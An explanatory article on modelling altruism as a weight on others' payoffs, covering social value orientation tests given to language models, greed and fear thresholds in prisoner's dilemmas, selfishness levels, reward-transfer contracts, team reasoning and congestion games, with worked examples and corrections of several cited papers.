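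Even a perfect measure of the altruism weight wouldn't predict cooperation perfectly, because cooperation also depends on what people expect from the other player. Pletzer et al. (2018) treat these expectations as a second influence on cooperation and consider whether SVO works partly through them. A prosocial person may cooperate more because they care more about the other player or because they assume the other player is also prosocial, and an altruism weight captures only the first reason.

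### Giving the questionnaire to language models

Researchers have also tried the slider on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, used a version with nine options per question. A model can answer these questions with nothing to gain or lose, so its score may not predict how it will act elsewhere.

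Saponara and colleagues tested this on eight models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B, and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the nine options. One prompt told the model it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and should choose the option it most preferred. The other told it it was an expert predicting what a participant would choose. They also ran each prompt with the options in reverse order.

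Asking for a prediction instead of a preference raised scores on average, and it moved GPT-5.4 from a self-interested score to a prosocial one. Reversing the order of the options lowered scores on average, particularly for Gemma and GPT-5.4 Nano, but raised GPT-5.4's score. The choices were the same in both orders, so a stable preference would have produced the same score each time.

A tendency to choose options by position could explain some of this. A model that always picked the first option would score 30.5° (prosocial) with the options in Saponara and colleagues' order, and 14.7° (individualistic) with the order reversed. It would appear less concerned for others without any change in how it weighed the two payoffs.

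The models' average scores all fell between 8° and 37°, which are also among the most common human scores. This similarity isn't very meaningful, because for an agent with a single weight the range covers almost everything from α just above 0 to α = 1. Someone who always picked the middle option would also score within it.

### Do models' scores match how they play?

Saponara and colleagues compared the scores with behaviour in a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to end the game or pass. The shared pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn for six turns. Whoever ends the game takes 75% of the pot and the other player gets 25%. If nobody ends it, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

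If a player expects the other to end the game on the next turn, passing on the first turn gives the player 10 less and the other 50 more, which is worthwhile if the player's altruism weight α is above 0.2. On the fifth turn, passing gives the player 90 less and the other 130 more, so α has to be above 0.69. A model that acted on a high altruism weight should therefore pass more often than one that acted on a low weight, at least if both expect the same from the other player.

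The experiment showed no such pattern. Some models ended the game almost every time, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal split. On average, the slider scores did not explain these differences. With only eight models, the experiment could have missed a modest relation, and it provides little information about models that reason before they answer. But for the eight models tested, a slider score is not good evidence of how they will treat another player.

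### Telling a model which orientation to adopt

The models did respond when given an orientation. Saponara and colleagues showed each model 56 sets of slider answers from real people, one set at a time, along with the resulting angle and its category. They presented the answers either as the model's own previous choices, adding that it must act accordingly, or as those of the person whose behaviour it had to predict, adding that this person would act accordingly.

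Higher angles made the models less likely to end the game, except on the last turn of the version that ends in nothing, where passing would hurt both players. The models' behaviour also became more like people's. The average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of ending the game shrank from 0.32 to 0.24 in that version and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version with an equal split.

This is an improvement, but from a poor starting point. In the version that ends in nothing, six of the eight models matched people less well than a coin toss on every turn would have, even after the models had received the human profiles. One of the two best matches came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which passed a comprehension test on the game less than 23% of the time. It evidently learned to associate the word "prosocial" with choosing to pass, without firmly understanding the payoffs. Saponara and colleagues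 conclude that the method doesn't require models to have stable social preferences, only to know how people with given preferences tend to act.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) took a similar approach with an older model, gemini-1.5-flash-002, in Port of Mars, a more complex game. Five players run a settlement on Mars, and each round they divide their time between maintaining it and earning points for themselves. If maintenance falls too far, the settlement collapses and everyone loses. The prompts explained social value orientation (SVO) to the players and assigned them angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°.

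Players with higher angles sacrificed more. The player at −15° spent about 3 units of time per round on maintenance and finished with 10 points on average, while the player at 60° spent 7 units and finished with 4 points. The −15° player also took 60% of its opportunities to gain points by damaging the settlement, compared with 20% for the 60° player. The settlement survived in 81% of games, and in 71% when the players couldn't talk to each other.

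Slumbers and colleagues describe these angles using the slider's category limits, but those limits apply to slider scores, not to the underlying preferences. An agent with a true angle of 60°, which corresponds to an altruism weight of 1.73, would score 52.91° on the slider and be classed as prosocial rather than altruistic. An agent with a true angle of −15° would score −7.82° and be classed as individualistic rather than competitive.

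The researchers had no human results by SVO to compare with, but they ran a related check by giving the model descriptions of four cultural outlooks that an earlier study had used to group human players. The simulated groups ranked in the same order as the human groups by how often they damaged the settlement for points. On maintenance, however, the simulated groups with a communal outlook spent about twice as much as the individualist ones, whereas the human groups hardly differed. At least in this case, the model exaggerated the effect of outlook on behavior.

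## How much altruism does it take to solve a prisoner's dilemma?

The payoffs determine how much a player has to care about the other player before cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player needs an altruism weight of 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. In some other prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating with a defector takes more altruism than cooperating with a cooperator, and in others it takes the same amount.

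Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, R (reward) to each player if both cooperate, P (punishment) to each if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) to a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

### The greed and fear thresholds

Suppose the other player cooperates. A player with altruism weight α then has a utility of R + αR from cooperating and T + αS from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if

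α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

This is the *greed threshold*. If the other player defects, cooperating gives S + αT and defecting gives P + αP, so cooperating is at least as good if

α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

This is the *fear threshold*. Both fractions divide what the player gives up by cooperating by what the other player gains from it.

If both players have the same weight, the two thresholds determine which kind of game the transformed game is.

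| Altruism weight | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Transformed game | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Defect | Defect | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
| Above the greed threshold only | Cooperate | Defect | Stag hunt | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Above the fear threshold only | Defect | Cooperate | Chicken | One cooperates and the other defects |
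| Above both thresholds | Cooperate | Cooperate | Harmony | Both cooperate |

Chicken is named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In a harmony game, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

As α rises from zero, a prisoner's dilemma can pass through chicken or a stag hunt before becoming a harmony game, but never both. If T − R is larger than P − S, the greed threshold is the higher one, and the game between the two thresholds is chicken. If P − S is larger, the game between them is a stag hunt.

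The greed threshold is below one if 2R > T + S, meaning mutual cooperation produces more joint welfare than one player exploiting the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) includes this among the inequalities that define a social dilemma, but it has no matching condition for the fear threshold, which is below one only if T + S > 2P. Otherwise, a player who cooperates with a defector loses at least as much as the defector gains, so even a player with a weight just below one will defect too.

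The thresholds, written as prosocial shares, are (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S). The same two fractions appear in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025).

### Three prisoner's dilemmas

In the game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the greed threshold is 2/3 and the fear threshold is 1/4. When α is between these thresholds, the game is chicken. With α = 1/2, for example, a player still defects against a cooperator but prefers cooperating with a defector (2.5 against 1.5). Moderate altruism therefore rules out mutual defection as an equilibrium without making mutual cooperation one. If one player cooperates and the other defects, joint welfare is 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection, but the defector gets all 5.

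When T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the greed threshold is only 1/3, but the fear threshold is 1, because cooperating with a defector lowers one's own payoff by 2 and raises the defector's by 2. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium at a weight of 1/3, while mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every weight below 1. Two players with α = 0.9 could still both defect if each expected the other to.

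In the donation game, each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both thresholds equal c/b, so there is no middle stage. If it costs $1 to give the other player $3, anyone with a weight above 1/3 cooperates and anyone with a lower weight defects, whatever they expect the other player to do.

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings). The resemblance is only in form, because in Hamilton's rule b and c are changes in reproductive success and r is a fact about ancestry, whereas α describes what an agent wants.

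### When players don't know what to expect

In most dilemmas a player has to guess what the other will do. Someone who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q should cooperate if

α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

The numerator is the expected cost of cooperating and the denominator is the expected benefit to the other player. The ratio is (1 + q)/(4 − q) for the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and (2 − q)/(2 + q) for the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0.

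| Expected chance that the other cooperates | Weight needed with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Weight needed with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 | Weight needed in the $1-for-$3 donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Trust in the other player therefore makes cooperation easier when fear is the main obstacle, but harder when greed is.

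The formula comes from *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026), a theoretical paper on players who know their own altruism weight but not each other's. In equilibrium, each player cooperates if their weight is above the cutoff, and the share of players above the cutoff matches the share that everyone expects to cooperate.

When greed is the main obstacle, there is only one such equilibrium in which everyone uses the same cutoff. Suppose that in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, people's weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3. Everyone would defect if they expected full cooperation and cooperate if they expected none. Expectations match behaviour when only people with a weight above 0.44 cooperate, which is about 54% of them.

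When fear is the main obstacle to cooperation, there can be several equilibria. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in Hashidate's example gives payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 and leaves the thresholds unchanged. The altruism weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. With the same preferences, everyone cooperates if they expect cooperation and defects if they expect defection.

In this example, though, the bad equilibrium, universal defection, lasts only if everyone is certain of it. If people expected 10% cooperation, 14% would want to cooperate, and if they then expected 14%, about 20% would. A narrower range of weights makes both outcomes more stable. If all weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, nobody cooperates if the expected rate is below about 35%, and everybody does if it is above about 67%.

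Cooperation can become a coordination problem even without private information, which Hashidate presents as the cause here. If two players both have a weight of 0.6 and know it, the transformed game is a stag hunt with the same two equilibria. The private weights add uncertainty about how many people will be on each side of the cutoff.

### Whose altruism counts?

Hashidate sees a contrast because of the paper's Proposition 3.1, which is about players who know each other's weights. According to the proposition, whether a player cooperates depends on the opponent's weight instead of the player's own. The two inequalities at the start of this section show that this can't be right in general.

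Suppose one player has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0 in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The altruist's weight is above both thresholds, so the altruist always cooperates, while the selfish player always defects. The proposition implies the opposite, that the altruist always defects and the selfish player always cooperates. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, it also implies that two selfish players always cooperate, although each would gain by defecting.

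The proposition is correct only for equilibria in which both players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if both options are equally good, and that depends on how often the other player cooperates. Each player's chance of cooperating must therefore make the other player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's weight. For example, if both players have a weight of 1/2 in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperates with probability 2/3. This kind of equilibrium requires both weights to lie between the thresholds. The proof also applies the result to weights outside that range, where it fails. The cutoff formula is unaffected because it doesn't rely on the proposition.

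### Does cooperation require confidence?

Hashidate also considers players who doubt their own beliefs. They guard against error by assuming that the opponent is less altruistic than their best guess, and the less confident they are, the less altruism they assume. In the example, T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and altruism weights are spread evenly between 0.11 and 1. A fully confident player thinks there is a 64% chance that the opponent's weight is above 3/7, the cutoff for someone who expects cooperation half the time. As the player's confidence parameter falls to 20, 5 and 1, this chance drops to 57%, 36% and 1%. On Hashidate's criterion, cooperation survives only if the chance is at least 50%, which requires a parameter of at least about 10.3.

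In this example, greed is the main obstacle to cooperation, so becoming more pessimistic about the other player should make a player more willing to cooperate. According to the cutoff formula, a player who expects a 64% chance of cooperation needs a weight of 0.55, while one who expects 36% needs only 0.32. The conclusion that doubt undermines cooperation therefore doesn't follow here.

The argument does work when fear is the main obstacle. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, someone with a weight of 0.6 cooperates if they expect cooperation 60% of the time, but defects if doubt lowers that expectation to 40%. Hashidate proposes testing whether, among people with the same social value orientation, those more confident in their beliefs about a partner's generosity cooperate more. The cutoff formula suggests a sharper test, since confidence should increase cooperation if P − S is larger than T −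 R and reduce it if P − S is smaller.

### Do the thresholds match how people play?

Experimenters had noticed that greed and fear were important before this theory was developed. According to Hashidate, Ahn and colleagues proposed in 2001 predicting cooperation rates from two ratios, (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S). A higher value of either predicts less cooperation. These ratios are the greed and fear thresholds written as prosocial shares, but they are calculated from the payoffs alone and don't include anyone's altruism.

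A 2016 experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini varied R while keeping T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1, so the fear threshold was always 0.2. The fourth column below gives the formula's cutoff for a player who correctly anticipated how many people would cooperate.

| R | Greed threshold | People who cooperated | Weight needed with correct expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 23% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 34% | 0.39 |
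| 5 | 0.5 | 51% | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.20 |

Cooperation rose as the greed threshold fell, as the theory predicts. The last column fits less well. The weight needed is practically the same for R = 3 and R = 4, yet cooperation was 11 percentage points higher in the second case. Either people's expectations were off, or something besides a fixed altruism weight affected their choices. (Working back from cooperation rates to people's weights raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

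### Games with more players and more options

Apt and Schäfer extend the greed threshold to games with any number of players and strategies. Their *selfishness level* is the smallest number *a* such that, when every player maximises own payoff + *a* × joint welfare, some outcome with the highest joint welfare is a Nash equilibrium. As before, *a* corresponds to an altruism weight of *a*/(1 + *a*) on every other player's payoff.

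To calculate it, start from a best outcome and consider every way in which a single player could gain by doing something else. The player resists the temptation if a × (the loss in joint welfare) is at least as large as their own gain. Each temptation therefore requires

a ≥ (gain to the deviator) / (loss in joint welfare).

The most tempting deviation determines the level for that outcome. If there are several best outcomes, the lowest of their levels counts. Apt and Schäfer leave out any best outcome from which a player could gain by moving to another best outcome, because joint welfare would stay the same and no multiple of it could deter the move.

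The result is simpler as a weight on each other player:

α ≥ (gain to the deviator) / (total loss to the others).

In a two-player dilemma where mutual cooperation is the best outcome, this is (T − R)/(R − S), the greed threshold. The table gives the values that Apt and Schäfer derive for several well-known games, along with the equivalent weights.

| Game | Selfishness level a | Weight on each other player |
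|---|---|---|
| Dilemma with n players: cooperating costs c and gives each other player b | c/[b(n − 1) − c] | c/[b(n − 1)] |
| Public goods game with n players and multiplier m | (n − m)/[n(m − 1)] | (n − m)/[m(n − 1)] |
| Traveler's dilemma with bonus b | (b − 1)/2 | (b − 1)/(b + 1) |
| Tragedy of the commons, Cournot competition | Infinite | 1 |

For the public goods game from the first section, with four players and a multiplier of 2, the second row gives the same weight as before, of 1/3 on each other player or 1 on their average. The selfishness level is 1/2, because a player who keeps a dollar gains 50 cents and lowers joint welfare by $1. These amounts don't depend on what the others contribute, so contributing is always the best choice above this weight.

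Whether larger groups need more altruism depends on whether adding a person dilutes the benefit to everyone else, so group size has opposite effects in the first two games in the table. In the n-player dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, the weight needed falls from 1/2 for two players to 1/20 for eleven, because each act of cooperation then benefits ten people instead of one. In the public goods game, the members share a fixed return, so the weight needed rises with group size towards 1/m.

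### A good outcome next to a bad one

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus a bonus b for the player who named it and minus a penalty b for the other. Two selfish players undercut each other down to 2, although they could have had 100 each.

With a bonus of 2, a player who switches from 100 to 99 receives 101 instead of 100, while the other player's payoff falls from 100 to 97. A weight of 1/3 is enough to prevent this, and every other deviation takes a smaller weight to prevent. With a bonus of 10, the required weight is 9/11, or about 0.82.

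But it is still an equilibrium for both players to name 2. A player who names a higher number loses b and gives the other player b, which isn't worthwhile for any weight below one. Once the weight reaches (b − 1)/(b + 1), both naming the same number is an equilibrium for every number from 2 to 100. So altruism makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but doesn't make it more likely than the other 98.

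The selfishness level doesn't capture this problem because it depends only on whether some best outcome is an equilibrium. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that in two-player dilemmas, adding just enough joint welfare to remove greed leaves players in a stag hunt if fear is the larger obstacle. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, the selfishness level is 1/2, equivalent to a weight of 1/3, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the weight reaches one. A stag hunt has a selfishness level of zero, even though selfish players may fail to coordinate in it.

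### When no weight below one is enough

Apt and Schäfer analyse a tragedy of the commons in which each player takes a fraction of a shared resource, and the value of each unit falls as the total taken rises. A player's payoff is their own share × (1 − total share). Joint welfare is highest when the players together take half of the resource.

Suppose two players each take 1/4, and one considers taking slightly more, 1/4 + x. This player would gain x/4 − x², and the other would lose x/4. The weight needed to prevent this is the ratio of the gain to the loss, 1 − 4x. This weight approaches one as x shrinks, so any player with a weight below one will take at least a little too much.

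Apt and Schäfer conclude that when a game's selfishness level is infinite, the players will not choose a best outcome however large a share of joint welfare they receive. That is true of their formula, in which the equivalent weight is always below one. But if every player has a weight of exactly one, everyone maximises joint welfare, and every best outcome is an equilibrium in any game. Altruism can therefore still make a best outcome an equilibrium when the selfishness level is infinite, but the weight has to be one.

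The infinite value also makes the problem look worse than it is, because players can get close to the best outcome even though they can't reach it. In the two-player commons, each player takes 1/(3 + α) in equilibrium. Selfish players achieve about 89% of the highest possible joint welfare, players with α = 0.5 achieve 98%, and players with α = 0.9 achieve more than 99.9%.

Cournot competition has the same structure. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The "best" outcome here is the output a monopolist would choose, which is best only for the firms. Customers pay more than they would if the firms were selfish, but joint welfare leaves them out because they aren't players. Firms that cared about each other's profits would therefore behave like a cartel.

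### Contracts that imitate altruism

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, look for a way to get selfish players to cooperate without changing what they want. Before the game, the players sign a binding contract to keep a share s of whatever they receive and to divide the rest equally among the others. With two players, each ends up with

s × own payoff + (1 − s) × other's payoff.

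This is the formula for a prosocial share of 1 − s, so a selfish player under the contract makes the same choices as an altruist with a weight of (1 − s)/s. The selfish player, though, cares about the other's payoff because the other has promised to hand over part of it.

Willis and colleagues calculate the self-interest level, which is the largest share of their payoffs that players can keep while cooperating is still the best choice whatever the others do. In a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is 3/4, equivalent to a weight of 1/3. Unlike the selfishness level, the self-interest level takes both greed and fear into account. Their stag hunt has a selfishness level of zero but a self-interest level of 2/3, so the players have to give away a third of their payoffs.

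They also prove that no player ever needs to keep less than an equal share, 1/n, of their own payoff. This result depends on their definition of a social dilemma, which requires joint welfare to rise whenever someone switches to cooperating. The game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 narrowly fails this requirement, because joint welfare stays at 4 when one of two defectors starts to cooperate.

With more players, it matters who benefits from whose cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games. In both, defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating produces 3 for others. In one game the other two players split the 3, and in the other it all goes to the next player in a circle. If everyone has to give equal amounts to the other two, they can keep 60% of their payoffs in either game. In the circle, however, each player can keep 75% by giving 25% to the one person whose cooperation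 benefits them and nothing to the third player.

The altruism weight needed is 1/3 in all of these cases, but the number of people it has to cover varies. An altruist loses nothing by caring about someone they can't affect, but a contract that pays that person gives money away without changing anyone's behaviour.

Contracts don't require anyone to be altruistic, but the players must be able to enforce them and need a currency that everyone values equally. In the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player ends up with 3 under a contract instead of 1.

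### Games that unfold over time

Both measures are hard to calculate when players make many decisions in a changing environment. Roesch and colleagues propose looking for critical states, in which the choice between a cooperative and an uncooperative policy forms a two-player dilemma. They calculate the selfishness level for each state and take the highest. Their formula, (T − R)/(2R − T), omits S from the full denominator, 2R − T − S, so it is correct only if S is zero. For T = 7, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1, it gives 0.67 instead of 1. In long games, where S will generally differ from state to state, using this formula could lead to seriously misjudging how much altruism the agents need.

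Their experiments didn't test the formula. They trained agents in two apple-harvesting games that were too complex for the calculation, so they set a by hand. Joint welfare improved noticeably in both games at a = 100, which is equivalent to an altruism weight of 0.99. Almost complete altruism helped these agents cooperate, but the experiments don't show whether much less would have been enough.

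*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) addresses that question for contracts. It estimates the self-interest level experimentally in three multi-agent environments. It starts with agents that learn to maximise only their own rewards, then has them exchange part of those rewards.

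## How do the equilibria of the transformed game differ from the original's?

Altruism can add equilibria to a game, remove them, or replace all of them. The table shows one example of each. In all three, both players have the same weight and the equilibria are pure, meaning nobody randomises.

| T, R, P, S | Altruism weight | Equilibria of the original game | Equilibria of the transformed game |
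|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.5 | Both defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| 3, 4, 1, 0 | 0.6 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Both cooperate |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | Both defect | One cooperates and the other defects |

In general, then, neither set of equilibria contains the other, and in the last game they have nothing in common.

An equilibrium also depends on each player's weight. Suppose two players with a weight of 0.5 both cooperate in the first game, and a selfish player then replaces one of them. The selfish player defects because that gives it 4 instead of 3. The remaining altruist now gets a utility of 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects too, and joint welfare falls from 6 to 4.

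### Why outcomes need scoring in original payoffs

Altruism changes which outcomes the players reach, but not the payoffs of those outcomes in the original game. Research on traffic and network games makes this distinction. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) distinguishes a player's direct cost from the perceived cost, which includes concern for others. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) defines the social cost of the altruistic game as the cost in the original game.

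Adding up utilities instead of payoffs counts some payoffs twice and, when the weights differ, can rank outcomes wrongly. Suppose that in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the row player has a weight of one and the column player is selfish. If both cooperate, their utilities are 6 and 3, for a total of 9. If only the row player cooperates, their utilities are 5 and 5, for a total of 10. Total utility is therefore higher when the selfish player exploits the altruist, although joint welfare is only 5 in that case and 6 if both cooperate.

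The total of the players' utilities doesn't measure enjoyment, because the utilities here only describe choices. Multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten would change the total without changing anything the player does. There is still a case for counting the enjoyment an altruist may get from seeing someone else do well.

### When everyone has a weight of one

When all players have a weight of one, they share a single objective, and every outcome that maximizes it is an equilibrium. Worse outcomes can also be equilibria, since an equilibrium only rules out improvements that one player can make alone.

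Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with three agents and two resources, which could be drivers and roads. On the first road, each driver's delay is 16 with one driver, 32 with two and 36 with three. On the second road it is always 45. If all three take the first road, the total delay is 108. One driver who switched would raise it to 109, so nobody switches, even though two drivers switching together would lower it to 106. In their second example, three altruistic drivers can get stuck at a total of 24 when 20 is possible. (Hoefer and Skopalik give the first figure as 32, but their delay functions yield 24.)

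A prisoner's dilemma can also keep its inefficient equilibrium after the transformation. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, use one with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. If both players maximise their average payoff, which is equivalent to a weight of one, each values mutual cooperation at 8, mutual defection at 6 and one-sided cooperation at 5. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating lowers the average from 6 to 5.

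In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) make the same claim about the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The claim is false for that game because a player with an altruism weight of one cooperates whatever the other does.

### Hi-Lo and "What should we do?"

In the Hi-Lo game, the players' interests coincide completely, yet there is still a bad equilibrium.

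| Hi-Lo | Column chooses High | Column chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. Because the two players' payoffs are always equal, an altruism weight of α multiplies every payoff by 1 + α, so any weight above −1 leaves the equilibria unchanged. More elaborate formulas don't rule out the Low equilibrium either, as Gold and Sugden point out. Inequity aversion has no effect when payoffs are equal. A wish to repay kindness doesn't rule out Low because, when both choose it, each is doing the best they can for the other, given the other's choice.

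*Testing team reasoning* reports that virtually all players choose High in the few experiments on the game. Explaining why this choice is rational is surprisingly hard. A player does best by matching the choice they expect from the other player, who is in the same position, so knowing that both are rational gives neither player a reason to expect High.

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold argue that the difficulty comes from each player asking "What should I do?" They propose that people can also use team reasoning, in which they ask "What should we do?" and then do their part. Gold and Sugden write team reasoning as an argument with four premises. Common knowledge of something means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

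1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that each member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that exactly one combination of actions achieves this.

Under team reasoning, I should do my part in the combination of choices that is best for the group, which in Hi-Lo means choosing High. An altruism weight changes only what each player wants, while team reasoning also changes who makes the decision, from the individual to the group.

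### Is team reasoning necessary?

The economist Ken Binmore objects to using this argument to justify cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, the payoffs should already include everything a player cares about, so a rational player must defect, and anyone who prefers to cooperate is playing a different game. Gold and Sugden accept this for players who see themselves as individuals. But they reply that someone who sees the game as a problem for the group is pursuing the group's payoff, and that no plausible change to the individual payoffs would explain why High is rational in Hi-Lo.

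Other explanations of why players choose High don't require a group agent. A player who doesn't know what to expect might assume that the other is equally likely to choose High or Low, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low 0.5. Gold and Colman object that if this argument were sound, the other player could follow it too and would certainly choose High, contradicting the assumption that both choices are equally likely. They make a similar objection to level-k theories, in which some players expect random choices, others respond to those players, and so on. These theories predict High, but only by assuming that players hold beliefs that are often wrong.

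They also reject the idea that people choose High because it stands out. This may describe how people choose, but it doesn't explain why standing out is a reason to choose something. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried adding a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but Harsanyi later abandoned it.

These objections are good if the aim is to derive High from perfect rationality, but they matter less for predicting behaviour or designing agents. High is the better choice whenever the other player chooses it with probability above 1/3, so even a poor estimate of that probability usually leads to the right choice. Gold and Colman acknowledge that experiments support rival theories as well as team reasoning.

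Supporters of team reasoning also disagree about when to use it. For Bacharach, whether someone thinks as part of a group is a psychological fact about how they see the situation, and each person thinks this way with some probability ω. In the dilemma with payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, if those who don't use team reasoning defect, the best plan for those who do is to cooperate when ω is above 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, team reasoners should cooperate even if they are certain that the other player will defect, as an agent with an altruism weight of one would.

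Sugden's team reasoners cooperate only if everyone benefits and they have some assurance that the others will cooperate too. In his later work, a convention only has to give everyone more than they could guarantee for themselves. Both players choosing Low meets that standard, so this version no longer singles out High.

Neither version shows that people ought to identify with a group. Gold and Colman doubt that instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to given ends, can settle this, because the ends must already belong to a particular agent. They think a moral argument is more promising.

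### Equilibria in which players randomise

When both players' weights lie between the greed and fear thresholds, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player's chance of cooperating makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a partner who cooperates with probability q, this requires

3q(1 + α) + 5α(1 − q) = 5q + (1 + α)(1 − q).

In the solution, a player cooperates with probability q = (4α − 1)/(1 + α), where α is the other player's weight. This probability rises from 0 to 1 as α rises from 1/4 to 2/3.

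Suppose Ann has a weight of 0.3 and Ben has a weight of 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, Ann's weight makes Ben cooperate 15% of the time, and Ben's weight makes Ann cooperate 87.5% of the time. Anyone who judged their altruism by how often they cooperated would wrongly conclude that Ann is more altruistic. Ben's average payoff is 4.21, and Ann's is 0.61.

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If each player adds α times the other's payoff to their own, the game becomes a stag hunt when α is between 1/3 and 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as well as mutual defection. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability q = 2(1 − α)/(1 + α), which falls as α rises.

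| Player's altruism weight | Partner's chance of cooperating, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Partner's chance of cooperating, payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 50% |

A higher altruism weight makes a player more willing to cooperate, so in a mixed equilibrium the partner's probability of cooperating has to change to keep the player indifferent. In chicken, the partner has to cooperate more often, because this makes defecting more attractive to the player. In a stag hunt, a more cooperative partner makes cooperating more attractive, so the partner has to cooperate less often.

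In a stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium is the threshold for how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating too. More altruistic players have a lower threshold, so the falling percentages in the last column don't mean that altruism does harm.

### When there is no pure equilibrium

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise, and this includes transformed games. But a transformed game may not have a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, and unequal altruism weights can eliminate one that the original game had.

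Hoefer and Skopalik show this with two identical roads and four drivers. Each driver on a road has a delay of 4, 8, 9 or 11 when the road has one, two, three or four drivers in total. Three of the drivers are selfish, and the fourth has a weight of one and so minimises the total delay.

With two drivers on each road, the total delay is 32. If the altruist moves to the other road, its delay rises from 8 to 9, but the total falls to 31 (three delays of 9 and one of 4). A selfish driver on the crowded road can then cut its delay from 9 to 8 by switching, which puts two drivers on each road again. The altruist then moves once more, and the cycle never ends. Four selfish drivers would settle with two on each road, and four altruists would settle with three on one road and one on the other.

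In this kind of game, called a congestion game, a pure equilibrium always exists if everyone has the same weight between zero and one. Hoefer and Skopalik also analyze the case where the weights differ. In the table, "hard" means that checking whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

| Game with unequal weights between 0 and 1 | Does a pure equilibrium exist? |
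|---|---|
| Symmetric game with two players and two strategies | Always |
| Delays that rise in a straight line with the number of drivers, on any network | Always |
| One road per driver, each extra driver adding at least as much delay as the last | Always, and it is quick to find |
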